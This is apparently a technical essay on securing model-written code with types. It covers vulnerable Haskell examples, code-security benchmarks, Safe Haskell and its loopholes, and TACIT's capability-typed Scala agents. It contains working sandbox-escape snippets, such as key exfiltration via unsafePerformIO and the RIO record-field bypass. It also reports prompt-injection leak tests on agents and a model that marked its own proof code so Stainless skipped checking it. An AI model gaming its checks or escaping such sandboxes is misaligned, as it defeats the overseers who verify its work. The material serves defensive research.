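`findUser` builds an SQL command by joining strings, which allows SQL injection. If a website visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the command ends in `WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. That condition is true for every row, so the visitor receives the whole table. Functional correctness fails because the function returns the wrong rows. Confinement also fails because part of the visitor's text runs as SQL, with database access the visitor was never given. GHC accepts the function because the name and the command are both strings.

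`readUpload` should read only from the uploads folder. But `..` in a path means the folder above, so when given the name `../config/key.txt`, the function reads a file outside the uploads folder. In Haskell, `FilePath` is another name for `String`, so the type allows a path to any file on the machine.

`deletePost` should check that the user may delete the post, but it never uses `user`. Any user can therefore delete anyone's posts, which violates both functional correctness and confinement. A version with the check would have exactly the same type. GHC can warn that `user` is unused, but printing the user's name would silence the warning.

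`login` returns the right answer, so ordinary tests would pass. But it also writes every password to a log file, where anyone with read access can find it, so confinement fails. The `IO` in its type allows any effect, so the type doesn't distinguish reading a password database from writing a log. Without an escape hatch such as `unsafePerformIO`, a function of type `String → String → Bool` couldn't write to the log, but it couldn't read a password database either.

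The other two functions have no effects at all:

```
sort :: Ord a => [a] -> [a]
sort xs = []

total :: [Int] -> Int
total xs = total xs
```

The constraint `Ord a` means that the program can compare values of type `a`. Both functions type-check but are functionally incorrect. This `sort` always returns the empty list, which has the required type. `total` calls itself forever. Type soundness allows this because a looping program can always take another step, and the type guarantees only that any result will be an `Int`.

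All six functions are type-safe and memory-safe, which is all that GHC guarantees.

### How often working programs are insecure

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* calls compilation in a typed language a "first-class safety filter" for AI-generated code. Neither a compiler nor an ordinary test would catch most of the faults above, so measuring how many get through the filter requires attacking the programs.

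*BaxBench* (2025) does this for web backends. It has 28 scenarios, such as a wiki or a shopping cart, and a model must write each one in 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The frameworks cover six languages, of which Go and Rust are statically typed and Python, JavaScript, PHP and Ruby are not. The benchmark runs each program, sends it ordinary requests to test whether it works, and then attacks it. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the published version, got 62% of programs working. On average, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

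Writing such exploits by hand is slow. von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, had GPT-5 write new scenarios, tests and exploits. Their system keeps an exploit only if it succeeds against a vulnerable program and fails against a repaired version of the same program. They checked 71 of the resulting exploits by hand and found one that was unsound. Of the 14 models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best scores. The last column is a calculation from the other two:

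| Scenarios | Working | Working and secure | Insecure, of those working |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| New, easy (one type of request) | 81% | 36% | 56% |
| New, medium (about three) | 84% | 40% | 52% |
| New, hard (about five) | 83% | 25% | 70% |

The model got the hard programs working as often as the easy ones, but fewer of the hard ones were secure. A program counted as secure if no exploit in the test suite succeeded, so the true number of secure programs could be lower. When von Arx and colleagues attacked the BaxBench programs with their own exploits, Sonnet's score for working and secure code fell from 60% to 44%.

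They also tried coding agents, which can run their programs and were told to write their own security tests. On the original BaxBench tests, GPT-5 produced working and secure programs 59% of the time as an agent and 52% of the time in a single attempt with a general reminder about security. Sonnet 4.5 did worse as an agent, succeeding 54% of the time, compared with 70% in a single attempt with the reminder.

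The mistake in findUser has become rare. In the recipe-site scenario, 95.9% of working programs resisted SQL injection, but only 37.7% resisted cross-site scripting, in which text from one visitor runs as code in another visitor's browser. Both attacks exploit the same error, treating a visitor's text as code. Models seem to have learned the standard defence against SQL injection without learning to avoid that error in general.

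Newer models do better, but they still write insecure code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families, covering three generations of each family. It used the 119 tasks from *CWEval* (2025), which are in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task asks for a single function with a security risk that the prompt doesn't mention, and each model attempted each task 100 times.

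Among the newest flagship models, the share of all programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, about 30% of its working programs were insecure. OpenAI's share fell from 30% with GPT-4o to about 10% with GPT-5, then rose slightly to 13% with Sol. These tasks are small, and whole applications give more room for error. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a run of BaxBench's 28 scenarios in the Python framework FastAPI in which 26 programs worked, but exploits broke 9 of those 26.

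Two weaknesses were nearly universal in every language, and both come from failing to remove line breaks from a visitor's text. In log injection, the program writes that text to a log, so the visitor can forge whole entries. In the other, the program puts the text in the header of a web response, which lets an attacker control what follows.

The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also introduced a fault that their predecessors had avoided. When asked for code to search a text, the older models wrote code that looked for the exact words. The newer models write code that treats the words as a regular expression, a search pattern that in some cases takes an enormous time to match. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can tie up the server. Like `total`, such a search has the right type, but the type doesn't limit how long it runs.

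### Are programs in statically typed languages more secure?

Of the five languages in CWEval, C, C++ and Go are statically typed, and JavaScript and Python are not. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that C had the highest average rate of insecure code among working programs, followed by Go and C++, and then by JavaScript and Python. C had the highest rate for 27 of the 32 models, and also when they counted only the weaknesses tested in all five languages.

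This does not mean that static types made the code less secure. C's type system is unsound, so the result for C is a poor guide to Haskell. And when the researchers read samples of the code, most of the large differences came from libraries:

| Weakness | Insecure share of working programs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a badly checked digital signature | Go 73%, C 71%, Python 4% | Python's library won't check a signature until the program names the permitted algorithm |
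| Loading untrusted data as live objects | Python 80%, JavaScript 0% | The Python prompt imports an unsafe loader, while JavaScript's loader is safe by default |

The gap between Python and JavaScript in the bottom row is as large as any between a static and a dynamic language. The languages also differed on file paths, where Go programs did best because models writing Go mostly added their own check that a path stayed inside its folder. C did badly on cross-site scripting because the model had to write its own function to sanitize text, whereas Python and Go need only a single call.

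The tasks on memory errors in C had the lowest rate of insecure code for every model. These are the errors that a type-safe language is best at preventing, so in this benchmark a sound type system would have helped most where models already did well. But the memory tasks were different from the others and may have been easier.

In BaxBench, models wrote less correct and less secure code for less popular frameworks. Rust and Python programs in these tests therefore differ in their type systems, their frameworks' defaults and how much similar code the model saw in training, and the results cannot separate the effects of the three. A cleaner experiment would have models write the same programs for the same libraries in JavaScript and TypeScript, which differ mainly in static types.

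None of these benchmarks includes Haskell. Neither does *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), whose 98 tasks come from Alibaba's industrial code in Java, C, Python, Go and JavaScript. Lang and colleagues tested Haskell, but on LeetCode puzzles, which don't involve an attacker. The share of well-typed, model-written Haskell that an attacker could exploit is therefore unknown, and the results for other languages give no reason to expect it to be small.

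### Making the bad query ill-typed

Programmers who rely on types can reply that the types in findUser are too loose, since they use String both for a database command and for whatever a visitor types. With separate types, the mistake becomes a type error.

A wrapper type holds an ordinary value inside a new type that only one module can create. Here is such a module for database queries:

```
module SafeSql (Query, Table(..), Column(..), selectWhere, runQuery) where

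data Query  = MkQuery String [String]
data Table  = Users | Posts
data Column = Name | Email

selectWhere :: Table -> Column -> String -> Query
selectWhere table column value =
  MkQuery ("SELECT * FROM " ++ tableName table ++
           " WHERE " ++ columnName column ++ " = ?") [value]

runQuery :: Connection -> Query -> IO [Row]
```

The brackets after the module's name list what other modules may use. The list includes the type Query but not its constructor MkQuery, so code elsewhere can get a Query only by calling selectWhere. A Query stores the visitor's text separately from the command, which has a question mark where the text belongs. runQuery, whose body is omitted here, sends the text to the database separately, so the database never parses it as SQL, whatever characters it contains.

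The function becomes:

```
findUser db name = runQuery db (selectWhere Users Name name)
```

The old version no longer compiles. It passes runQuery a String, and GHC reports that it expected a Query.

The same method works for file paths. A module can export a type SafePath, a function that turns a string into a SafePath only if the path stays inside the uploads folder, and a version of readFile that accepts nothing else. For permissions, the module can require proof that a check took place:

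```
permitDelete :: User -> PostId -> IO (Maybe DeletePermit)
deletePost   :: DeletePermit -> IO ()
```

permitDelete looks up whether the user may delete the post and returns either a permit or Nothing. Since deletePost accepts only a permit, code that skips the check has nothing to pass to it. Such a permit is a capability, an unforgeable value without which code cannot perform a given effect.

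Wrapper types help much less with `sort` and `total`. A module could define a type `Sorted` for lists in order, but the empty list is in order, so the bad `sort` could still return it. `total` could loop forever whatever its type. Ruling out such faults requires a specification and a proof, which languages such as Lean are designed to support.

Some of the benefit doesn't depend on static types. A logging function that removed line breaks would prevent log injection in Python as well as in Haskell. Python's signature library already protects careless authors by requiring an extra argument. Static types add a check, before the program runs, that every call goes through the safe function.

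### Can models write the wrappers?

Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025), in *TypePilot*, tested whether models can use types in this way in Scala, a statically typed language. Their system calls a model three times, first to write the program, then to list its vulnerabilities, and finally to rewrite it using Scala's type system to remove them. They compared this with a plain request and with a single request that asked for safe code and recommended the type system.

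Five of the nine tasks carried a risk of injection, such as putting a visitor's name on a web page or searching for a file by name. Three open models attempted these five tasks with each method, and the resulting 15 programs per method were judged by hand. With the plain request, 1 of the 15 fully resisted injection. With the single request for safe, typed code, 6 did, and with all three calls, 14 did, although one of those 14 failed the check for whether it compiled and worked.

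The improvement is large, but it's unclear how much came from types. The three-call method also gave the model a list of the faults to fix, and the experiment had no version that supplied the list without recommending types. The models were weak by current standards, and the tasks were tiny.

The paper's claim that the plain version of its file search example is open to command injection is also doubtful. This version passes the name to the search program as a separate argument, without going through a shell (the program that interprets typed commands), so shell commands hidden in the name would do nothing.

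The improved version of the same program lets other code bypass its filename check. It defines a type Filename and a function that creates one only from letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens, but the model did not make the constructor private. Any other code can write `new Filename("../../secret")`, and the result type-checks. Filenames are therefore guaranteed to be valid only if every other author calls the checking function, even though the type appears to guarantee this by itself.

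### The wrapper module and the choice of interface

A wrapper moves trust from all the code that builds queries to one module. For SafeSql, the recipient has to trust that:

- tableName and columnName return the right names and runQuery really does send values separately;
- the export list leaves out MkQuery;
- no exported function creates a Query from arbitrary text.

The last condition is easy to break by accident. If the module's author derives Read for Query, GHC generates a function that builds a Query from its printed form. Any program could then turn a string it built into a Query without naming MkQuery. Practical database libraries also tend to need a function that accepts unusual queries as plain text, and any such function brings back the vulnerability when a caller passes it a joined string.

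Reviewing one module is still far easier than reviewing every query in a program. The review is also reusable, which fits the proposal in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* that people certify modules for AI systems to build on.

The export list protects the wrapper only if the model delivers Haskell. GHC's renamer enforces export lists before any Core exists. Core Lint cannot enforce them, because the optimiser routinely copies library code, including private constructors, into the programs that call it. A model that delivered Core could apply MkQuery to any string, and Lint would accept the result. This is another reason for a recipient to ask for Haskell.

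Whoever chooses the interface must be as trustworthy as whoever writes the module. If delivered code may import the original database library as well as SafeSql, it can bypass the wrapper. The types can also be subtly wrong. Suppose a DeletePermit recorded only that some check had succeeded, and deletePost took the post as a separate argument. A user could then get a permit for their own post and use it to delete someone else's. To prevent this, the permit has to contain the post it applies to. Even then, delivered code could call permitDelete with an administrator as the user, unless User is also a wrapper that only the login module can create.

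A model should not define the interface that its own code has to satisfy. Sternfeld and colleagues asked models to write programs for Stainless, a tool that proves properties of Scala code. Most attempts did not compile. In one that did, the model had marked its factorial function and the supporting proof with an annotation that makes Stainless skip them, so the program passed without Stainless checking whether the function was correct. Nobody had told the model to evade the check, but it controlled both the code and what the tool would examine.

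### What a polymorphic type can fix

Some types restrict behaviour without any wrapper module. By parametricity, every System F function of type ∀a. a → a is the identity. A Haskell function of this type can also loop or stop with an error, but if it returns anything, it returns its argument.

The type [a] → [a] looks similar but constrains a function much less. The function must still work for every element type, so it cannot change, compare or create elements. But it can drop, repeat and rearrange them, and its result can depend on how many there are. The identity function, list reversal and the function that always returns the empty list all have this type.

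What the type does guarantee has an exact form. For every function g, and leaving aside functions f that loop or crash:

```
map g (f xs) = f (map g xs)
```

Here map g applies g to each element of a list. The equation means that applying g to the elements before f runs gives the same result as applying it afterwards. Philip Wadler made such results well known in 1989. He called them "theorems for free" because they follow from the type alone.

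The equation is useful for testing. Suppose a test finds that f [0,1,2] = [2,0]. To predict f on the letters x, y and z, let g turn 0 into x, 1 into y and 2 into z:

```
f [x,y,z]  =  f (map g [0,1,2])
           =  map g (f [0,1,2])
           =  map g [2,0]
           =  [z,x]
```

A single test therefore shows what f does to every list of three elements, whatever their type. Each other length needs a separate test, because f may behave differently there.

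The type of `sort` guarantees less because its `Ord a` constraint lets the function compare elements, so the equation holds only if `g` preserves their order. The type still guarantees that every element of the result came from the original list. The type `[Int] → [Int]` would not guarantee even that, so a faulty `sort` could insert a 7. Both types allow a version that always returns an empty list.

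The same reasoning can protect a secret. This version of login receives the password as a value of an unknown type s, together with a function that checks it:

```
login :: ∀s. (s -> IO Bool) -> s -> IO Bool
login check password = check password
```

The body of `login` can still write to any file, but it cannot put the password in the log because it has no way to turn a value of type `s` into text. Only the caller's code can treat `s` as `String`. The function can still be wrong, since replacing its body with `return True` preserves its type but lets everyone in.

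Parametricity holds only if code cannot bypass the type system. With `unsafeCoerce`, `login` could convert the password back to a `String` and log it as before.

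## Safe Haskell: running a stranger's code on the strength of its types

Safe Haskell is a mode of GHC that blocks the ways Haskell code can bypass the type system, so that a recipient can rely on the types in a stranger's code. Terei, Mazières and colleagues explain in *Safe Haskell* (2012) that they designed it for cases such as a server that compiles and runs Haskell source from untrusted clients. Someone who receives code from a language model is in much the same position.

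### An attack behind the type a → a

By parametricity, a function of type a → a can only return its argument, loop or stop with an error. This one also sends a private key to an attacker:

```
import System.IO.Unsafe (unsafePerformIO)

echo :: a -> a
echo x = unsafePerformIO (do
  key <- readFile "/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa"
  upload key
  return x)
```

Here `upload` stands for any function that sends text over the network. The block in brackets reads a file and uses the network, so it has type `IO a`. `unsafePerformIO` has type `IO a → a`, so applying it removes the `IO`. When the caller uses the result of `echo`, the upload runs and the caller gets `x` back unchanged. `echo` could also send `x` by using `unsafeCoerce`.

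GHC's developers can't delete these functions, because good libraries depend on them. ByteString, a popular library for handling text and binary data, uses raw memory operations internally for speed but gives its users ordinary pure functions. Safe Haskell therefore has to stop a stranger's code from calling the unsafe functions directly, while still letting it use libraries like ByteString.

### The loopholes

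`unsafePerformIO` and `unsafeCoerce` are the best-known loopholes, but several language features are just as dangerous:

| Feature | What an attacker could do with it | Rule in Safe Haskell |
|---|---|---|
| `unsafePerformIO`, `unsafeCoerce` | Hide effects, or turn any type into any other | Code may not import the modules that provide them |
| Template Haskell | Use constructors that another module keeps private | GHC bans it |
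| Foreign imports | Give a C function that deletes files the type of a pure function | The declared type must include `IO` |
| Newtype deriving | Convert values inside another module's private data | GHC bans it |
| Rewrite rules, which tell the optimiser to replace one expression with another | Change what other modules' code does | GHC ignores them |
| Hand-written instances of Typeable, a class for comparing types at run time | Make two different types look the same, then convert between them | GHC must generate the instances |

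Newtype deriving is the least obvious item on this list. Terei and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a module that exports a type called MinList, which is a list with a fixed minimum. The module's insertion function adds a number only if it is greater than the minimum. The constructor is private, so every MinList should follow this rule. An attacker can break it as follows:

1. Define a newtype `I` over `Int` and give it the opposite ordering, so that small numbers count as large.
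2. Build a MinList of `I` values with a minimum of 1. The insertion function now accepts 0 and −5 but refuses 2, 3 and 4.
3. Use newtype deriving to get a function that converts a MinList of `I` into a MinList of `Int`.

The result is a list of ordinary integers that contains 0 and −5 despite its minimum of 1. Roles, which GHC added in 2014, let a library's author forbid such conversions, but the author has to remember to do so. According to the *Safe Haskell* chapter of GHC's manual, this is why the ban on newtype deriving remains.

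### A plug-in that can use only approved files

The manual's main example is an application that runs plug-ins from possibly malicious authors. It gives them a restricted version of IO, called RIO, which can only read and write files that the application approves. The central part of the module, slightly adapted, is:

```
{-# LANGUAGE Safe #-}
module RIO (RIO, runRIO, rioReadFile, rioWriteFile) where

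newtype RIO a = UnsafeRIO { runRIO :: IO a }

rioReadFile :: FilePath -> RIO String
rioReadFile path = UnsafeRIO (do
  allowed <- pathOK path
  if allowed then readFile path else return "")
```

An RIO action is an ordinary IO action inside a wrapper. The constructor `UnsafeRIO` adds the wrapper and `runRIO` removes it. The module exports the type, `runRIO` and the two file functions, but not `UnsafeRIO`. This extract omits the module's definition of how to run one RIO action after another.

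The plug-in is a module called Danger that must export one action, `runMe`, of type `RIO ()`. The application runs it with `runRIO runMe`. If `runMe` had type `IO ()` instead, the application would not compile.

Suppose the author wants to overwrite a system file that `pathOK` would refuse. Here are three attempts:

```
runMe = writeFile "/etc/hosts" ""
  -- rejected: the type is IO (), not RIO ()

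runMe = UnsafeRIO (writeFile "/etc/hosts" "")
  -- rejected: UnsafeRIO is not in scope

runMe = return (unsafePerformIO (writeFile "/etc/hosts" ""))
  -- rejected: Safe code cannot import unsafePerformIO
```

Ordinary Haskell stops the first two. Only Safe Haskell stops the last.

However, the module has a hole, which is also in the 2012 paper's version. The curly brackets make `runRIO` a record field, and Haskell's rules for records let any module that imports a field replace its contents, even if the constructor is private. The author can therefore start with a harmless RIO action and swap in a different IO action:

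```
runMe = (return ()) { runRIO = writeFile "/etc/hosts" "" }
```

The repair is to define `runRIO` as an ordinary function, which can remove the wrapper but not add it:

```
newtype RIO a = UnsafeRIO (IO a)

runRIO :: RIO a -> IO a
runRIO (UnsafeRIO action) = action
```

The designers of Safe Haskell left this gap in a module of about 25 lines, so a recipient should have an expert review any wrapper that has to withstand hostile code. The review should include `pathOK`, which must handle paths containing `..`, like the one that defeated `readUpload`.

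### Safe, Trustworthy and package trust

Each module belongs to one of three classes:

- **Safe**: GHC has checked that the module avoids the loopholes and imports only trusted modules.
- **Trustworthy**: the module may use unsafe features, but its author claims that other code can't misuse what it exports. ByteString is an example.
- **Unsafe**: Safe code may not import the module.

If a module has no label, GHC works out whether it is Safe or Unsafe. It never infers Trustworthy, because that is a promise from a person.

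By default, GHC accepts any module labelled Trustworthy. A hostile author could therefore deliver a module labelled Trustworthy that exports `unsafePerformIO` under another name, and a module labelled Safe that imports it. The option `-fpackage-trust` prevents this by making GHC accept a Trustworthy module only if the person compiling the program has declared that they trust its package. The recipient should also set Safe on the command line when compiling the delivered code, because this overrides any label in the source file.

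Package trust is off by default because it broke builds in the first release. Library authors labelled their modules Safe, and the libraries then failed to compile for users who had not declared trust in the libraries' dependencies.

The recipient still has to trust a lot of code. When Terei and colleagues sorted the modules of base, GHC's standard library, they had to label 59 of them, about two-thirds, Trustworthy. GHC could confirm only 23 as Safe.

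A module can also be labeled Safe and still be unsuitable for strangers to import. ezyang's *Unintuitive facts about Safe Haskell* gives the example of an internal module that exports the constructor of a type for web pages. The module uses no unsafe features, so GHC infers that it is Safe. But a stranger who imports it can build a page containing a malicious script, which the rest of the library was written to prevent. The library's author has to label such a module Unsafe by hand.

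### What Safe Haskell promises

The manual promises four properties for code in the safe language:

- **Referential transparency**: a function without `IO` in its type has no side effects and always gives the same result for the same argument.
- **Module boundary control**: code can use only what other modules export.
- **Semantic consistency**: importing a safe module doesn't change the meaning of existing code that doesn't depend on it.
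- **Strict subset**: code that compiles in the safe language means the same as it does in ordinary Haskell.

The 2012 paper also lists type safety as a guarantee in its own right.

These properties do not include confinement, so a Safe module may delete all the user's files if the function that does so has `IO` in its type. Terei and colleagues left confinement out because applications need different security policies. Safe Haskell makes types and module boundaries reliable, and a library such as RIO uses them to enforce a particular policy. For a website that evaluated Haskell expressions from anonymous visitors, Terei and colleagues wrote a six-line policy that forbade all input and output.

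### Limits

Safe Haskell does not protect the recipient's computer during compilation. For example, a source file can make GHC run any program as a preprocessor. The manual recommends compiling unreviewed code inside a container or under an account with very few permissions.

Safe Haskell does not limit time or memory either. The earlier function `total`, which calls itself forever, is allowed. A time limit inside the Haskell program may not help, because GHC's runtime normally interrupts a thread only when the thread allocates memory, and a tight loop may never allocate any. ezyang advises using the operating system to control such programs.

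Bugs in GHC's type checker can also break the guarantees. GHC's *Type families + hs-boot files = unsafeCoerce* describes one found in version 7.8.3. It uses a type family F to which two modules give conflicting definitions:

```
type instance F a b = b     -- in module B
type instance F a b = a     -- in module D
```

Module B uses its definition of `F` to write a function of type `F a b → a → b` that returns its first argument. Module D uses its own definition to pass a value of type `a` as that argument and gets it back with type `b`. This is equivalent to `unsafeCoerce`. GHC detects the conflict if it loads all the modules together, but not if it compiles them separately. The program compiled even when its main module was labelled Safe.

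Core Lint probably wouldn't catch this bug if it checked one module at a time, since each module is consistent with its own definition of F. But Lint also has code that compares type family definitions in pairs and rejects conflicting ones, and a recipient could run that code on the definitions from the whole program at once.

### Who uses it, and whether to keep it

Safe Haskell has few known users. In *Safe Haskell?* (16 April 2021), Eisenberg asked the Haskell community who relied on it. He wrote that GHC contained hundreds or perhaps thousands of lines of delicate code to support it, and that nobody was sure which of its guarantees held. He cited the type family bug as evidence that Safe Haskell did not reliably exclude `unsafeCoerce`. He expected to propose removing Safe Haskell unless users objected.

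The clearest reported use of Safe Haskell was in lambdabot, a chat program that evaluates Haskell expressions typed by anyone in the channel. Bertram Felgenhauer replied that lambdabot was designed around Safe Haskell. It also ran the code in an operating-system sandbox, which he regarded as a second line of defence. On 20 April, Eisenberg said he had changed his mind and now wanted to renovate Safe Haskell as part of a wider security effort, though he did not offer to lead one.

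Hécate (2022) reopened the question in *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, arguing that GHC's developers should either invest in Safe Haskell or drop it. Hécate's main criticism was that the developers have to remember to forbid each dangerous extension. They did not forbid DerivingVia, a more general form of newtype deriving, until May 2021.

In the discussion that followed, Viktor Dukhovni argued that checking code before it runs is too brittle to contain hostile programs that share memory with trusted ones. He cited the many escapes from Java's sandbox and preferred isolation by the operating system. Chris Smith, who had used Safe Haskell in 2011 and 2012, agreed that it was no longer worth the effort but thought some critics had misunderstood it. He wrote that a false label in a library can't compromise a recipient who uses package trust unless the recipient has chosen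 to trust that library. Iavor suggested taking the labels out of source files and letting each recipient list trusted modules in a separate file.

Commenters were more critical of Safe Haskell in a forum thread also titled *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?* Two who had run students' code saw no use for it there. One had just searched submissions for `unsafePerformIO` and found that endless loops were the real problem. The other preferred ordinary sandboxes, which work for every language.

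GHC's developers have neither removed Safe Haskell nor rebuilt it, but they still maintain its labels. *5 commits* (Marge Bot, 2026), an automated notice from 20 May 2026, lists a change that replaces Trustworthy with Safe in base wherever possible. This helps recipients because GHC now checks modules whose authors they previously had to trust.

### Export lists and Safe labels in Core

Safe Haskell's rules apply to Haskell source. If the plug-in's author could deliver Core instead, this definition would escape from RIO, even after the repair to `runRIO`:

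```
runMe : RIO ()
runMe = writeFile "/etc/hosts" "" ▷ sym (rioAxiom @())
```

Here `rioAxiom`, of type ∀a. RIO a ~ IO a, is the newtype's axiom, like `ageInt` in the earlier example, so the cast is well-typed. In GHC's source, Core Lint checks that the axiom has the right number and kinds of arguments and the right roles. It doesn't check whether the module exports the constructor.

A comment in GHC's source summarises what Lint looks for: type errors, type variables out of scope, local variables out of scope, ill-kinded types and incorrect unsafe coercions. Export lists and Safe labels are not among them. Nor could Lint check them with the information it receives, which is the Core program, the target platform, the variables in scope and some settings. On this reading of the code, Lint enforces almost none of what the RIO sandbox needs:

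| Requirement | How GHC enforces it in Haskell | What Core Lint does |
|---|---|---|
| Only the RIO module can turn IO into RIO | Export list | Accepts the cast in any module |
| No `unsafePerformIO` | Safe's import rule | Accepts it as a function of type IO a → a |
| Imports only from trusted modules | Safe and package trust | Does not check where a name comes from |
| No C functions with falsely pure types | Safe's rule on foreign imports | Accepts the declared type |
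| No conversions inside private data | Ban on newtype deriving | Accepts them if the roles allow it |
| `runMe` has type `RIO ()` | Type checker | Can confirm the type |

Lint can't enforce these rules, because optimised Core legitimately contains private library code. A recipient would need a separate check, run once on the delivered Core before any optimisation.

### A checker for strangers' Core

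Such a checker would have to add at least the following rules.

The recipient lists the functions, types and constructors that delivered code may use. For the plug-in, these would be the two RIO file functions, the functions that combine RIO actions, and some pure library functions. The program that reads the Core must also look up each imported function's type itself, because Lint accepts whatever type is attached to each use of an imported name. GHC's front end takes that type from the library, but if a hostile author could attach their own, they might give the identity function the type ∀a. ∀b. a → b, which would turn it into `unsafeCoerce` under a harmless name.

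**Permitted primitives.** Banning `unsafePerformIO` by name is not enough, because an author can rebuild it in Core. In GHC, IO is a newtype over a function that takes a token representing the state of the outside world. The primitive `runRW#` supplies such a token, so, leaving out some type arguments:

```
perform : ∀a. IO a → a
perform = Λa. λ(m:IO a).
  case runRW# (m ▷ ioAxiom @a) of { (# s, x #) → x }
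```

The checker has to exclude `runRW#`, along with the raw memory operations and foreign calls.

Delivered code may use a newtype's axiom only if it may also use the newtype's constructor. This rule blocks both `rioAxiom` and `ioAxiom`. The checker must also reject Core's universal coercions, which can assert that any two types are equal. Lint usually only warns about obvious misuses of these coercions, and compilation continues.

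Conversions inside another type, as in the MinList attack, need a further rule. GHC's *Allow more coercions in Safe Haskell* proposes one for Haskell source that would also work for Core. It allows the conversion if the enclosing type has an explicit role annotation that permits it. If there is no annotation, all the enclosing type's constructors must be in scope.

**Restrictions on the program's form.** Every case expression must be exhaustive. The code may not contain rubbish literals, which the optimiser uses as placeholders, or rewrite rules, because Lint checks that the two sides of a rule have the same type but not that they mean the same thing.

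A list of permitted features is safer than Safe Haskell's list of forbidden ones because it excludes each new extension until someone approves it. When GHC's developers add a dangerous extension, as they did with DerivingVia, a list of forbidden features leaves it available until someone notices.

The same approach works for Haskell source with much less effort. One participant in the forum thread suggested compiling users' modules with access to a single custom package that exports only approved functions. GHC already enforces export lists and supplies the correct types for imported names, so the recipient would mainly have to write and review that package, ban dangerous extensions, and limit the program's running time and memory.

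## TACIT and LACUNA: agents that act by writing capability-typed Scala

The few known users of Safe Haskell ran code written by people. The closest working system for code written by a model is TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). TACIT makes an AI agent submit Scala code that must compile in a restricted mode before it runs. Scala, which Odersky designed, is a typed language with strong support for functional programming, like Haskell.

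An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading files or sending email. Most agents call one tool at a time. With TACIT, the agent writes a short program in which the tools are ordinary functions:

1. The agent sends a piece of Scala code to the TACIT server.
2. The Scala compiler checks it in safe mode, with capture checking turned on.
3. If the code compiles, TACIT runs it and returns the output. If not, the agent gets the compiler's error messages and can try again.

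Safe mode is Scala's counterpart to Safe Haskell. Scala's *Safe Mode* explains that it bans unchecked type casts, run-time reflection and other escape hatches, and lets code use a library only if the library is also written in safe mode or is labelled `@assumeSafe`. As with Trustworthy in Safe Haskell, a person has to confirm that a library with this label is safe. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* points out that agent-written code cannot apply the label to itself.

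### Capture sets

Haskell's `IO` type shows that code may have effects, but not which ones. Scala's capture checking is more precise. It treats a file handle or a network connection as a capability, and each function's type includes a capture set that lists the capabilities the function can use.

Suppose `f` is a handle to one file. The function `s => f.write(s)` takes a string and writes it to that file, so its type is `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` is the type of functions' results when they return nothing useful. There are three kinds of function type:

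| Type | Capabilities the function may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | None, so the function is pure |
| `String ->{f} Unit` | Only `f` |
| `String => Unit` | Any |

A program may pass a function with a smaller capture set where a larger one is allowed, but not the reverse. Code that requires a pure function therefore cannot receive one that writes to `f`.

Capture sets also limit how long a capability lasts. An agent gets access to a folder by calling `requestFileSystem`, which creates a capability `fs`, passes it to a block of code and cancels it when the block ends. An agent might try to keep its access by returning a function that uses `fs`:

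```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The inner function has type `() ->{fs} String`. But `later` exists outside the block, where there is no `fs`, so its type cannot mention `fs` and the compiler rejects the program. TACIT still needs a run-time check that each path lies inside the folder, because the types do not describe the contents of strings.

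### Classified data

TACIT's main protection for secrets is a wrapper type called `Classified`. When the agent reads a file from a protected folder, it gets a `Classified[String]` instead of a `String`. The wrapper has no function that returns its contents to the agent. The agent can only transform them with `map`, which requires a pure function:

```
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

Here is an accepted use, followed by a rejected one:

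```
val key = readClassified("secrets/api-key.txt")

key.map(k => k.trim)                 // accepted
key.map(k => { println(k); k })      // rejected
```

The first call removes spaces from the key and returns a new `Classified[String]`. The second tries to print the key. Printing requires a capability, here called `io`, so the function has type `String ->{io} String`, but `map` requires `String -> String`. In Odersky and colleagues' tests, agents wrote code like this, including one attempt to print a GitHub key, and the compiler rejected it.

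A sandbox would not stop this kind of leak, because the agent has permission both to read the file and to send text to the company that runs its model. The harm comes from sending the file's contents to that company.

The agent can still work with data it cannot see. If it prints a classified value, the user sees the contents on a separate channel and the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. For tasks that need a language model, such as summarising a confidential contract, the agent can send the wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, usually one running locally. The summary it returns is also wrapped. The compiler treats this second model as a pure function, so the user has to make sure it does not store the text or pass it on.

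A function inside `map` could leak the secret by throwing an exception whose message contains it. Scala does not track exceptions in types, because almost any operation can cause one, for example by running out of memory. TACIT therefore catches exceptions at runtime and hides their contents.

### Testing for leaks

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections (instructions planted in the files that the agent reads), for a total of 120 trials. In another 11 trials the user asked for the secrets, 5 times openly and 6 times under a pretext, such as claiming to be an administrator replacing passwords.

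With the `Classified` wrapper, neither of the two models leaked a secret in any of the 131 trials. Without it, the results were:

| Model | Leaks in 120 injection trials | Leaks in 11 malicious requests | Secure overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 2 | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 3 | 8 | 91.6% |

The overall percentages make the unprotected models look safer than they were, because most of the trials were injections that the models usually resisted. MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them. Across both models, the wrapper changed the outcome in 13 of 262 trials.

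The wrapper did not stop the agents from completing the ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet did worse without the wrapper partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

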